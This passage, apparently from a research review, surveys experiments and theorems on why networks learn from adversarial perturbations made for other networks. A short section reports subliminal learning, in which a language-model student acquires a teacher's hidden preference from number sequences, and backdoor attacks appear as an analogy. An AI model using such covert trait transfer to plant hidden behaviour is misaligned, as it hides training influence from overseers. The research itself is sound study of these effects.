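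These measurements also help explain the results with a robust source network. For an adversarially trained network, the smallest sufficient change averaged 1.61, more than three times the 2019 limit. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained source at that limit, they got 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with shifted targets. The two groups trained their robust networks differently, so the 1.61 is only a rough guide. The 25.2% is close to the 23.5% that Goh obtained from leaked robust features alone, so it is a more sensible baseline than 10% for random-target results on CIFAR-10.

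### Perturbations that fool only one network

To make perturbations that would not transfer, Nakkiran trained ten additional ResNet-18s, $C_1,\dots,C_{10}$, and changed the direction of each PGD step to

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L_C(x,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L_{C_i}(x,y)\Big).$$

The first term pushes the source network $C$ towards the target class $t$, as before, and the second pushes the other ten networks towards the image's original class $y$. These perturbations fooled the source network about 99% of the time, but they made a newly trained ResNet-18 choose the target class in only 1.7% of cases with the $L_2$ limit and 0.8% with the $L_\infty$ limit. The corresponding rates for ordinary PGD were 82.5% and 52.1%.

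Students trained on these pictures scored 2.8% and 2.5% on ordinary photographs. They predicted the shifted class 70.8% and 75.9% of the time, so they had learned from the visible content. The size limits and labels were the same as in Nakkiran's successful version, so neither the limits alone nor the labels alone could have produced the earlier result.

The second term makes a dog picture look more like a dog to the ten networks. On a shifted-target set, this strengthens the misleading link between dog features and the label "frog", which might make the student fail even if the perturbation still contained some frog features. Crawford and colleagues' version with random targets avoids this problem because extra evidence of a dog then predicts nothing about the label. Their student scored 11.3%, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. With shifted targets, the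 score was 7.8%.

Crawford and colleagues also found that non-transferring perturbations survive data augmentation much less often than ordinary ones. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255. The attacked network still gave the target class for 95.1% of the ordinary examples, but for only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, and it returned to the original class for 85.7% of the non-transferring ones. A student trained with augmentation may therefore rarely receive a non-transferring pattern intact, which could contribute to its failure.

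### One pattern for many pictures

An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most pictures. Park and colleagues found theirs by minimising the loss for the target class averaged over many pictures:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_C(x+\delta,t)\big].$$

These patterns seem likely to be easier to learn from. When magnified, they show recognisable parts of the target class, such as a bird's head, and they still fool the network to some extent after being shifted several pixels sideways. Ordinary perturbations look like noise, and on ImageNet-M10 they stopped working when Park and colleagues shifted them by more than eight pixels.

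Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found a similar contrast in trained ImageNet classifiers. They compared a network's class scores for the picture alone, the perturbation alone and the two together. With a universal perturbation, the combined scores closely followed those for the perturbation and were almost unrelated to those for the picture. They concluded that the universal perturbation supplies the features and the picture acts as noise. The scores for an ordinary perturbation alone were only weakly related to the combined scores. Zhang and colleagues did not train new networks on the perturbations, so their findings don't show what a network can learn from them.

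Park and colleagues trained students on universal perturbations and found them much worse training data than ordinary perturbations. On ImageNet-M10 with random targets, the student scored 23.2% with universal perturbations and 74.5% with ordinary ones under the same $L_2$ limit. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 23.3% and 64.3%. Because a universal pattern fails on some pictures, they removed those failures and shrank the ordinary set to match. Using more distinct patterns helped only slightly.

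Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from leaked robust features. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the universal-perturbation student scored 26.5%, and a linear classifier trained on the same data but limited to a robust network's features scored 22.3%. With shifted targets, where leakage should lower accuracy, a student still scored 19.1%. So universal perturbations contain some useful non-robust features, but not many.

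Accuracy dropped quickly as more pictures had to share a pattern, from 74.5% for one picture per pattern to 57.1% for two, 34.3% for sixteen and 19.1% for 256. Even if two pictures sharing a pattern each get only half of the allowed change, that can't account for the fall to 57.1%, because perturbations made for single pictures at half the size gave 76.6%. Park and colleagues suggest that a shared pattern has to interact with different non-robust features in different pictures.

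The poor results are consistent with the link between transfer and learning seen across architectures. Zhang and colleagues made universal perturbations that caused the networks they were made for to classify 50% to 83% of images as "sea lion". In networks from another family, the rate never exceeded 1.7%. The perturbations transferred better between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are closely related, at 14% in one direction and 45% in the other.

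### Changing only a few pixels

Kumano and colleagues also tried $L_0$ perturbations, which limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. A person may well notice the altered pixels, so these perturbations fit the idea of an invisible feature less well than the others.

On CIFAR-10, students scored 54.9% with random targets and 16.8% with shifted ones. The second figure is low, but still well above the 5.8% from a robust source. The scores were 28.4% and 0.71% on MNIST (handwritten digits), and 10.5% and 1.31% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). Students can therefore learn something from few-pixel perturbations, but visible content easily overwhelms them. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few changed pixels can't override a garment that fills much of the picture.

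Their random targets also differ slightly from those in 2019 because they exclude each picture's own class. A picture of a dog could get any label except "dog", so its visible content is mildly misleading rather than uninformative, which makes the test a little harder.

### Starting from noise instead of a photograph

Accuracy on the feature-matched set fell to 45.6% when optimisation started from noise instead of photographs, even though Ilyas and colleagues used ten times as many steps for noise. But with features from an adversarially trained network, starting from noise lowered accuracy only slightly, from 85.4% to 84.1%, and the resulting images resembled the originals.

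The non-robust images made from noise look unnatural, but that alone may not explain the drop. *Data from Model* (2020) reports that a network trained on images extracted from another network can perform about as well as one trained on the original images, even though the two sets look completely different.

Kumano and colleagues trained students on uniform noise with ordinary size-limited perturbations added. On CIFAR-10, students did no better than guessing with any of three attacks. On MNIST they scored between 27.9% and 33.2%, and on Fashion-MNIST between 26.2% and 30.2%, although they had never seen a real digit or garment and the noise had no visible content to learn from. On Fashion-MNIST, few-pixel perturbations gave 26.2% when added to noise but only 10.5% when added to pictures of clothing. These perturbations therefore did contain something useful, but the student failed to learn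 it when clothing was also present.

### The results side by side

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures. "Unrelated labels" covers random targets and feature matching, because in both the label is independent or nearly independent of what the starting picture shows. Source and student have the same architecture in every row. Where a row lists several attacks, the accuracies are in the same order.

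| Dataset | Source and student | Perturbation and limit | Unrelated labels, % | Shifted labels, % | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | ResNet-50 | $L_2$, 3 | 87.9 | 64.4 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 63.3 | 43.7 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | ResNet-50 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 55 | 44 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, robust source | $L_2$, 0.5 | 25.2 | 5.8 | Ilyas and colleagues |
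| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Feature matching from a photograph | 87.7 | – | Ilyas and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Feature matching from noise | 45.6 | – | Ilyas and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Ordinary PGD | 62.0 | 33.4 | Crawford and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Non-transferring | 11.3 | 7.8 | Crawford and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | $L_2$, 2.5 | – | 33.2 | Nakkiran |
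| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | – | 23.7 | Nakkiran |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Non-transferring $L_2$, 2.5 | – | 2.8 | Nakkiran |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Non-transferring $L_\infty$, 8/255 | – | 2.5 | Nakkiran |
| ImageNet-M10 | ResNet-18 | $L_2$, 3 | 76.6 | – | Park and colleagues |
| ImageNet-M10 | ResNet-18 | $L_2$, 6 | 74.5 | – | Park and colleagues |
| ImageNet-M10 | ResNet-18 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 78.7 | – | Park and colleagues |
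| ImageNet-M10 | ResNet-18 | Universal $L_2$, 6 | 23.2 | – | Park and colleagues |
| ImageNet-M10 | ResNet-18 | Universal $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 26.5 | 19.1 | Park and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | $L_2$, 1 | 64.3 | – | Park and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Universal $L_2$, 1 | 23.3 | – | Park and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | $L_2$; $L_\infty$; few pixels | 77.1; 77.2; 54.9 | 42.8; 51.5; 16.8 | Kumano and colleagues |
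| MNIST | Six-layer convolutional | $L_2$; $L_\infty$; few pixels | 92.9; 89.1; 28.4 | 38.4; 10.3; 0.71 | Kumano and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST | Six-layer convolutional | $L_2$; $L_\infty$; few pixels | 54.8; 61.4; 10.5 | 25.1; 22.9; 1.31 | Kumano and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | The same three, on noise | 10.2; 9.7; 9.9 | – | Kumano and colleagues |
| MNIST | Six-layer convolutional | The same three, on noise | 27.9; 31.9; 33.2 | – | Kumano and colleagues |
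| Fashion-MNIST | Six-layer convolutional | The same three, on noise | 30.2; 26.2; 26.2 | – | Kumano and colleagues |

### Sound, text and tables

All the studies in the table used images. Mouton and colleagues extended the random-target method to biomedical images, and Li and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet, another image dataset, in their comparison of training objectives.

The experiment would carry over to audio with few changes. A recording is also a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one too slightly for a listener to notice. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A researcher would have to decide which word substitutions count as small, or perturb the numbers a network uses to represent the words. Tables of data raise a similar problem because changes in different columns, such as age and income, have no common scale. A feature is non-robust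 only relative to a set of permitted changes, so the answer for text and tables would depend on which changes the researcher permitted.

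## Why can a second network learn from perturbations made for the first?

A second network can learn from the perturbations because the attack adds a similar pattern to every picture given the same label, while the visible content differs from picture to picture and largely cancels out. Simple arithmetic is enough to show this for a linear classifier. Two theorems extend the result to small neural networks, but neither covers the deep networks used in the 2019 experiments.

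### A linear example

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a source classifier sorts pictures into two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is a picture with the average picture subtracted and $w$ is a vector of length 1. The perturbation of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ that most favours a target $t$ is $\varepsilon t w$. Each picture $x_i$ gets a random target $t_i$, the perturbation $\varepsilon t_i w$, and the new label $t_i$.

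The student multiplies each perturbed picture by its label and averages the results. (A linear classifier that starts from zero weights moves in this same direction in its first step of gradient descent.) Since $t_i^2=1$, the labels cancel in the perturbation term but not in the picture term:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\,(x_i+\varepsilon t_i w)=\varepsilon w+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i x_i.$$

If pictures are the size of CIFAR-10's, with 3,072 values that each have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical picture has length 13.9, and a perturbation with $\varepsilon=0.5$ is less than 4% as long. But the pictures enter the average with random signs, so averaging over 50,000 of them shrinks their contribution by a factor of $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx 224$, to a length of about 0.06. The perturbations all point the same way, so their average keeps the full length of 0.5. The student's direction therefore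 has a cosine of about 0.99 with $w$, an angle of roughly 7 degrees.

The cosine drops to 0.63 when the student has only 500 pictures. It drops by the same amount when the student has all 50,000 pictures but $\varepsilon$ is reduced to 0.05.

The student recovers $w$ whether or not $w$ classifies real pictures well. If the source's $w$ were a random direction, the student would learn it just as accurately and do no better than chance on real pictures.

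Perturbations made for real networks have some of this simple structure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, collected one-step perturbations from a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10 and labelled each with its picture's class. A linear classifier separated them by class almost perfectly and also worked on perturbations of test pictures. With higher learning rates or other attacks, the separation was less clean, but the perturbations were still much easier to classify than the pictures.

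Their proof covers two-layer networks whose weights are random or nearly so. About half of the hidden units are active for any picture, so two different pictures share many active units, and their gradients point in partly the same direction. This explains why a student can easily read the label from a perturbation, but it can't explain why the student then recognises clean photographs, because the result holds even for an untrained network, which has learned nothing about dogs or ships.

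### Labels that contradict the picture

Now let each target be the opposite of the true class $y$, so $t=-y$. This is the two-class version of shifted targets. Suppose the classes are equally common, with average pictures $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The visible content no longer cancels, and the student's direction becomes $\varepsilon w-\mu$, plus a little noise. Its score for the average picture of class +1 is

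$$\mu\cdot(\varepsilon w-\mu)=\varepsilon\,w\cdot\mu-\lVert\mu\rVert^2.$$

The score is positive, and therefore correct, only if $\varepsilon\,w\cdot\mu>\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. In the most favourable case, $w$ points along $\mu$, and the perturbation must be longer than $\mu$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ on CIFAR-10-sized pictures, the two average pictures can then differ by at most about 4.6 brightness steps out of 255 per colour value. If they differ by 10, even then the visible difference contributes more than twice as much to the score as the perturbation, and the student gives the wrong class.

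The 2019 experiments showed that real students do better than this on shifted targets. One likely reason is that what gradient descent learns after more than one step also depends on how reliable each pattern is. Suppose pictures have two independent features, one visible and one hidden. The visible feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3 within each class. The hidden feature averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A source that divides each feature's class difference by its variance relies almost entirely on the hidden feature, so its perturbations mainly change that feature. The table shows what two students learn from the relabelled pictures.

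| | Class average | Standard deviation | Average under its new label | Weight if the student averages | Weight if it divides by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | ±1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.11 |
| Hidden feature | ±0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 45 |

If the features follow normal distributions, the averaging student classifies 37% of clean pictures correctly and the other student 68%, compared with 73% for the source. A non-robust feature of this kind is easy both to learn and to attack because a perturbation of 0.5, though tiny compared with the picture, is five times the feature's typical variation.

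### A network trained on perpendicular pictures

Along with their experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues proved that a small neural network can behave much like the averaging student. Their network sorts inputs into two classes and has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the hidden weights, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps for an unlimited time.

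The main assumption is that the training pictures are nearly perpendicular to one another. If there are $N$ of them, all of length $R$, the inner product of any two can be at most $\gamma^3R^2/(3N)$ in size. By an earlier theorem of Frei and colleagues, the trained network then makes the same decisions as the linear function

$$f(z)=\sum_{n=1}^N\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. In other words, the network compares a new picture $z$ with each training picture and checks which class it resembles more.

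The gradient of this function is the same everywhere, $q=\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$, so an attack on it adds $\varepsilon t\,q/\lVert q\rVert$. The perturbation is thus a weighted sum of the source's training pictures, with one class added and the other subtracted. A student that trains on pictures perturbed in this way, under the same conditions, makes its decisions by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\lVert q\rVert}.$$

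As in the linear example, the first term comes from the relabelled pictures and the second from the perturbations. The second term is the source's score times a positive number, so the student and source make the same prediction whenever this term is larger in magnitude than the first.

With random labels, the perturbation term is usually larger than the picture term. For a test picture that weakly resembles all the training pictures, the perturbation term grows like $d/\sqrt N$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, while the picture term grows no faster than $d/N$. Kumano and colleagues proved that for large enough $N$ and $d$, the two networks agree with probability at least 99.99%. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest. The proof also assumes that a test picture's resemblances to the two classes don't mostly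 cancel.

If the perturbations are added to random noise instead of pictures, the theorem holds without the exceptions or that extra assumption. The student can then correctly classify every picture the source trained on without having seen any of them.

Kumano and colleagues used artificial data to test whether one network can learn from perturbations made for another. They trained the first network on 1,000 examples of 10,000 random values each, then trained the second on 10,000 new noise examples with perturbations added. The second network classified 99% of the first network's examples correctly, compared with 50% for a network trained on the same noise without perturbations. Accuracy fell to 63% when each example had 100 values instead of 10,000, and to 65% when the second network trained on 100 perturbed examples instead of 10,000.

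The source's labels in this test were random, so there was no general pattern to learn. The perturbations passed on labels that the source had memorised. The theorem therefore explains how information gets from source to student, but it doesn't show whether that information generalises to new data. In the 2019 experiments, the evidence that it does comes from testing the student on photographs that neither network had trained on.

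The theorem's conditions also don't fit the scale of those experiments. At most 3,072 pictures with 3,072 values each can be mutually perpendicular, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 pictures. The perpendicularity condition must also hold after the attack, which limits $\varepsilon$ to about $0.58\,R/\sqrt N$. With the numbers from the linear example, that limit is 0.036, while Ilyas and colleagues used 0.5.

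The same limit makes it hard to explain success with opposite labels. If the pictures are exactly perpendicular, equally long and equally weighted, the perturbation term dominates only when $\varepsilon>R/\sqrt N$. The theorem doesn't allow an $\varepsilon$ that large, so the student would reverse every one of the source's decisions.

In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues try to get around this by assuming that each picture splits into a robust and a non-robust part, and that the source uses only the non-robust part. They conclude that the student agrees with the source on inputs built from non-robust parts. But they don't derive the key estimate, that the relabelled pictures contribute little for such inputs. It is hard to see why they would contribute little, since they still contain their own non-robust parts, now with the wrong labels.

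### A wide network and any data

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the restriction on the pictures and instead requires the network to have a very large number of hidden units.

| | Theorem for perpendicular pictures | Theorem for wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Nearly perpendicular | Any |
| Hidden units | Any number | At least on the order of $d^2$ |
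| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Perturbation | Follows the linear boundary, must be very small | One gradient step, any size |
| Where student and source agree | Nearly all inputs, if $N$ and $d$ are large | Inputs that meet three conditions |

The proof uses an effect called lazy training. In a very wide network, training moves each hidden unit's weights only slightly, so almost every unit that is active for a given picture at the start is still active for it at the end. Up to small errors, the network's output then depends linearly on the changes in its weights, and those changes are sums of training pictures. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation of picture $x_n$ points in the direction

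$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n,$$

where $T$ is the source's training time and $\xi_n$ is an error. The first part can grow in proportion to $T\sqrt d$ while the error stays roughly constant, so with more pixels and longer training the perturbation looks more like a sum of training pictures.

With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the probability that a randomly initialised unit is active for both pictures. Similar pictures therefore get more weight. Since $\Phi$ is an average over all possible random units, it is the same for any two wide networks of this design, so the student can start from random weights independent of the source's and still learn the source's pattern.

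For random labels, the theorem describes the source and the student with two simpler functions:

$$\hat f(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n}y_n\Phi(x_n,z)\langle x_n,z\rangle,\qquad \hat g(z)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{n}\Phi(x_n^{adv},z)\sum_{k}y_k\Phi(x_n,x_k)\langle x_k,z\rangle.$$

The two networks very probably agree on a test picture $z$ if $\hat f(z)$ and $\hat g(z)$ are both far enough from zero and have the same sign. Being far enough from zero ensures that the error terms can't change either network's decision. Requiring the same sign comes close to assuming the conclusion, so we need to know when that condition holds.

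Kumano and colleagues' sufficient condition is that $z$ resembles the pictures of one class and is negatively correlated with those of the other, with few exceptions. The condition allows more exceptions the closer the units are to linear ($\gamma$ near 1), and is strictest for ordinary ReLU units.

A more general version of the theorem allows any choice of labels, but it adds a term for the visible content to the threshold for $\hat g(z)$. Random labels make that term small when there are many pictures, but opposite labels don't, so the theorem gives much weaker support for success with shifted targets.

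The experiments used Gaussian data, MNIST (ones against twos) and Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts against ankle boots). On Gaussian data, a student trained only on the perturbations did better as the number of dimensions rose, and the results became more stable as the networks got wider. About 100 hidden units were enough, although $d^2$ for an MNIST digit is above 600,000. This suggests that the width requirement is much stricter than necessary. Kumano and colleagues report the best result from several learning rates, without error bars.

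### Beyond two layers

According to both theorems, perturbations consist of training images added and subtracted pixel by pixel. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that this description leaves out the more abstract features that deep networks compute and that attacks probably exploit.

Earlier results suggest the omission matters. In the theorem for perpendicular pictures, every picture gets the same pattern, apart from its sign. Universal perturbations also give many pictures the same pattern, and Park and colleagues found that students trained on them learned far less than students trained on ordinary perturbations. Much of what a deep student learns must therefore depend on how the perturbation fits the individual picture, and neither theorem explains this well.

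The theorems also assume that the source and the student have the same architecture. A student with different units would have a different $\Phi$, and the formulas do not apply to convolutional networks or transformers. The evidence that a VGG-16 can learn from a ResNet-50's perturbations is purely experimental.

Finally, both proofs need labels. In the linear example, the student finds $w$ because it multiplies each perturbation by the same $t$ that the attack used. Contrastive, masked and diffusion models train without $t$, so the theorems don't cover what they learn from these pictures.

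### Subliminal learning

Language models can also pass on information that people can't see in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model (the student) on the numbers, and its preference for owls rose substantially. They found the effect only when both models started from the same trained weights. They also proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if the two share starting weights. Their summary doesn't discuss non-robust features.

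A network can learn from another network's perturbations without sharing its weights. In the 2019 experiments, some of the networks trained on the perturbations had a different architecture from the one that made them, and the wide-network theorem assumes that the two networks' starting weights are independent.

Later work has made the contrast less sharp. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that shared starting weights are necessary, because the teacher turns a preference into number patterns in an essentially random way that only a matching student can decode. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights aren't necessary. Among small Pythia language models, 97% of students trained by an identical model showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, with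 a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, this fell to 19% of students and a median of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another model family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Shared weights therefore greatly strengthen subliminal learning but are not essential to it. Subliminal learning can give the student an arbitrary trait of the teacher, such as a preference for owls, whereas training on CIFAR-10 perturbations makes the student better at classifying real photographs.

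## Do these features help contrastive, masked and diffusion learners?

Non-robust features taken from a supervised network help contrastive, masked and diffusion learners much less than they help another supervised network. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment that Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023. On CIFAR-10, a supervised network trained on these features kept 91% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary photographs, while the self-supervised networks kept 31% to 51%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the supervised network kept about 65% and the self-supervised networks kept 14% or less.

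Li and colleagues motivated the experiment with an analogy to backdoor attacks, in which someone typically adds a meaningless pattern, such as a small coloured square, to training pictures with one label. A classifier can learn to associate the square with the label "ship", even though the square is not a real feature of ships. Li and colleagues therefore thought that helping a supervised classifier was too weak a test of a feature.

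The analogy is imperfect. Real photographs of ships don't contain the square, so learning it doesn't help a model classify them, but students trained on non-robust features classify real photographs well above chance.

### Features as filters

In the 2019 definitions, a feature turns a picture into a single number. Li and colleagues instead define a feature as a filter $g$ that turns a picture into another picture, for instance by keeping only the edges or only the colours. Feature matching loosely fits this definition, since it turns a photograph of a truck into a picture that looks like a dog but that the source network represents as a truck.

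A learning paradigm $T$ is a training method with its own loss function $L_T$. Training on filtered pictures produces the encoder

$$f_T^{(g)}=\underset{f}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_T(f(g(x)),y)\big].$$

The label $y$ appears in the formula for the sake of supervised learning, and the self-supervised losses ignore it. The usefulness of $g$ under $T$ is the accuracy of the best linear probe $p$ on this encoder:

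$$U_T(g)=\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbf{1}\big[p(f_T^{(g)}(x))=y\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This formula uses the ordinary picture $x$ instead of the filtered one, $g(x)$. The encoder must therefore learn something from the filtered pictures that also works on real photographs.

Some paradigms reach higher probe accuracy than others even on ordinary photographs. To allow for this, Li and colleagues divide by $U_T^{\mathrm{nat}}$, the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches after training on unfiltered pictures. They call the result relative usefulness:

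$$r_T(g)=\frac{U_T(g)}{U_T^{\mathrm{nat}}}.$$

The cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the lowest of these ratios over a chosen set of paradigms $\mathcal{T}$:

$$r_{\min}(g)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\,r_T(g).$$

Li and colleagues describe the 2019 notion of usefulness as the special case in which $T$ is supervised learning. That fits the 2019 experiments, but the 2019 formula, $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]\ge\rho$, has no term for the learner and measures only how a pattern correlates with the labels. A pattern could satisfy it and still score badly on the new measure, because some learners never pick the pattern up.

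### A worked ratio

The contrastive result on CIFAR-10 shows what the ratios mean in practice. Li and colleagues report a relative usefulness of 0.433 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. In an appendix, they give the accuracy of a contrastive model on clean CIFAR-10 pictures as 78.51%. If this is the model behind the ratios, the encoder trained on non-robust features scored

$$0.433\times 78.51\%\approx 34.0\%,$$

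and the encoder trained on robust features scored about 62.1%.

Guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so a useless feature would get a ratio of 0.127 here rather than zero. If we count only accuracy above chance, the non-robust features kept 24.0 of 68.5 percentage points, or 35%. That is poor compared with supervised learning, but their 34% accuracy is still more than three times chance. Ilyas and colleagues took accuracy well above chance as evidence that features are useful, and by that standard these features are somewhat useful to a contrastive learner too.

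### Why the minimum is a severe standard

A feature's final score is its minimum across paradigms, so one bad result is enough to give it a low score. Adding another paradigm can lower the score but never raise it. Whether a feature counts as "truly useful" therefore depends on which paradigms the researcher includes.

For example, a filter that kept only colour would probably score badly under SimCLR, whose training discourages reliance on colour. That would probably make its overall score low too, even though people use colour to tell a lemon from a lime. Dividing the SimCLR score by SimCLR's accuracy on ordinary photographs wouldn't correct for this, because SimCLR can do well on those by using shapes.

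### How Li and colleagues ran the experiment

Li and colleagues used feature matching to build two altered training sets from each dataset. They matched features from an ordinary supervised network to make the non-robust set, and features from an adversarially trained network to make the robust set. The matching started from randomly chosen images and ran for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet.

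The $L_2$ limit of 0.5 applied only to the non-robust images. It was the same for both datasets, although a Tiny-ImageNet image has four times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image.

They then trained a separate model for each paradigm on the natural, robust and non-robust versions of each dataset. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training set.

| Paradigm | CIFAR-10 model | Epochs | Tiny-ImageNet model | Epochs |
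|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-18 | 50 | ResNet-18 | 100 |
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | ResNet-18 | 2,000 | ResNet-18 | 1,000 |
| Masked (MAE) | ViT-t, a very small vision transformer | 2,000 | ViT-b, a much larger one | 1,000 |
| Diffusion (DDPM) | U-Net, a convolutional design | 1,000 | U-Net | 1,500 |

These settings come from the paper's appendix, but the main text lists the supervised network as a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues used common defaults and saw no need to tune them, because they were interested in the nature of the features rather than the highest possible accuracy.

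After this training, they froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on the encoder's training set, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on Tiny-ImageNet. For SimCLR and the masked autoencoder, the probe's input was the encoder's output. For the diffusion model, it was the output of the fourth upsampling layer, averaged over all positions in the image.

Li and colleagues then tested the encoder and probe together on the dataset's natural test images. This is a harder test than their formula describes, because they fitted the probe to altered images, while the formula uses the best possible probe for natural images.

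### The results

The table lists all the published ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean a model trained on the altered pictures did as well as one trained on natural pictures. The last two rows contain some errors.

| | CIFAR-10, non-robust | CIFAR-10, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.880 |
| Contrastive | 0.433 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.775 |
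| Masked | 0.307 | 0.896 | 0.134 | 0.691 |
| Diffusion | 0.512 | 0.831 | 0.141 | 0.861 |
| Cross-paradigm score, as printed | 0.307 | 0.791 | 0.134 | 0.672 |
| Score credited to Ilyas and colleagues | 0.823 | 0.854 | 0.396 | 0.407 |

On CIFAR-10, the supervised network did slightly better with non-robust features than with robust ones. All three self-supervised models did much better with robust features. Among these three, the masked autoencoder benefited least from non-robust features on CIFAR-10, but the contrastive model benefited least on Tiny-ImageNet. So the results don't show which of these objectives suits non-robust features worst.

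The Tiny-ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because the supervised network also did worse there with non-robust features, scoring 0.645 against 0.880 with robust ones. Whatever caused this gap may also have lowered the other models' scores. But it can hardly be the whole explanation, since the supervised network's 0.645 is almost nine times the contrastive model's 0.074.

Even with a ratio of 0.074, the contrastive model probably did better than guessing. Guessing among 200 classes is right 0.5% of the time, so the model beat it if its accuracy after ordinary training was above 6.8%. The margin is small in absolute terms, however. If the ordinary accuracy was 40%, for example, the model trained on non-robust features scored only 3%.

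With robust features, scores under the self-supervised paradigms ranged from 0.691 to 0.896, and the masked autoencoder lost almost a third of its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues say that robust features nearly match natural ones under these paradigms, but that description is more favorable than the scores support.

The table has no error bars, so small differences in it don't mean much. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Li and colleagues varied the data augmentation for a supervised network trained on a robust version of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures ranged from 77.8% with no augmentation to 82.5% with flips, crops and colour changes. A choice like this could easily account for a difference of 0.05 between two ratios. The gaps between robust and non-robust features under self-supervised learning are much larger, from 0.32 to 0.72.

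These gaps also appear in the average over the four paradigms, not only in the minimum. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features average 0.54 and robust features 0.85. On Tiny-ImageNet, the averages are 0.25 and 0.80.

### Errors in the last two rows

The last row is supposed to show what Ilyas and colleagues found with supervised learning alone. Its value for robust features on CIFAR-10, 0.854, matches the 85.40% accuracy in their 2019 paper, but that is a raw accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the ratios in the rest of the table. Its value for non-robust features, 0.823, doesn't match the 87.68% they reported.

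Dividing the 2019 accuracies by an ordinarily trained network's 95.25% gives ratios of 0.897 for robust features and 0.921 for non-robust ones, close to Li and colleagues' supervised ratios of 0.880 and 0.914. Both groups found non-robust features slightly more useful than robust ones to a supervised network on CIFAR-10, so the correct figures support Li and colleagues' experiment better than the printed ones do.

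The Tiny-ImageNet values in that row, 0.407 and 0.396, are harder to explain. Ilyas and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, not Tiny-ImageNet. The values can't be the raw accuracies behind Li and colleagues' own supervised ratios either. Dividing each value by its ratio should give the same natural accuracy, but it gives 46% for one and 61% for the other.

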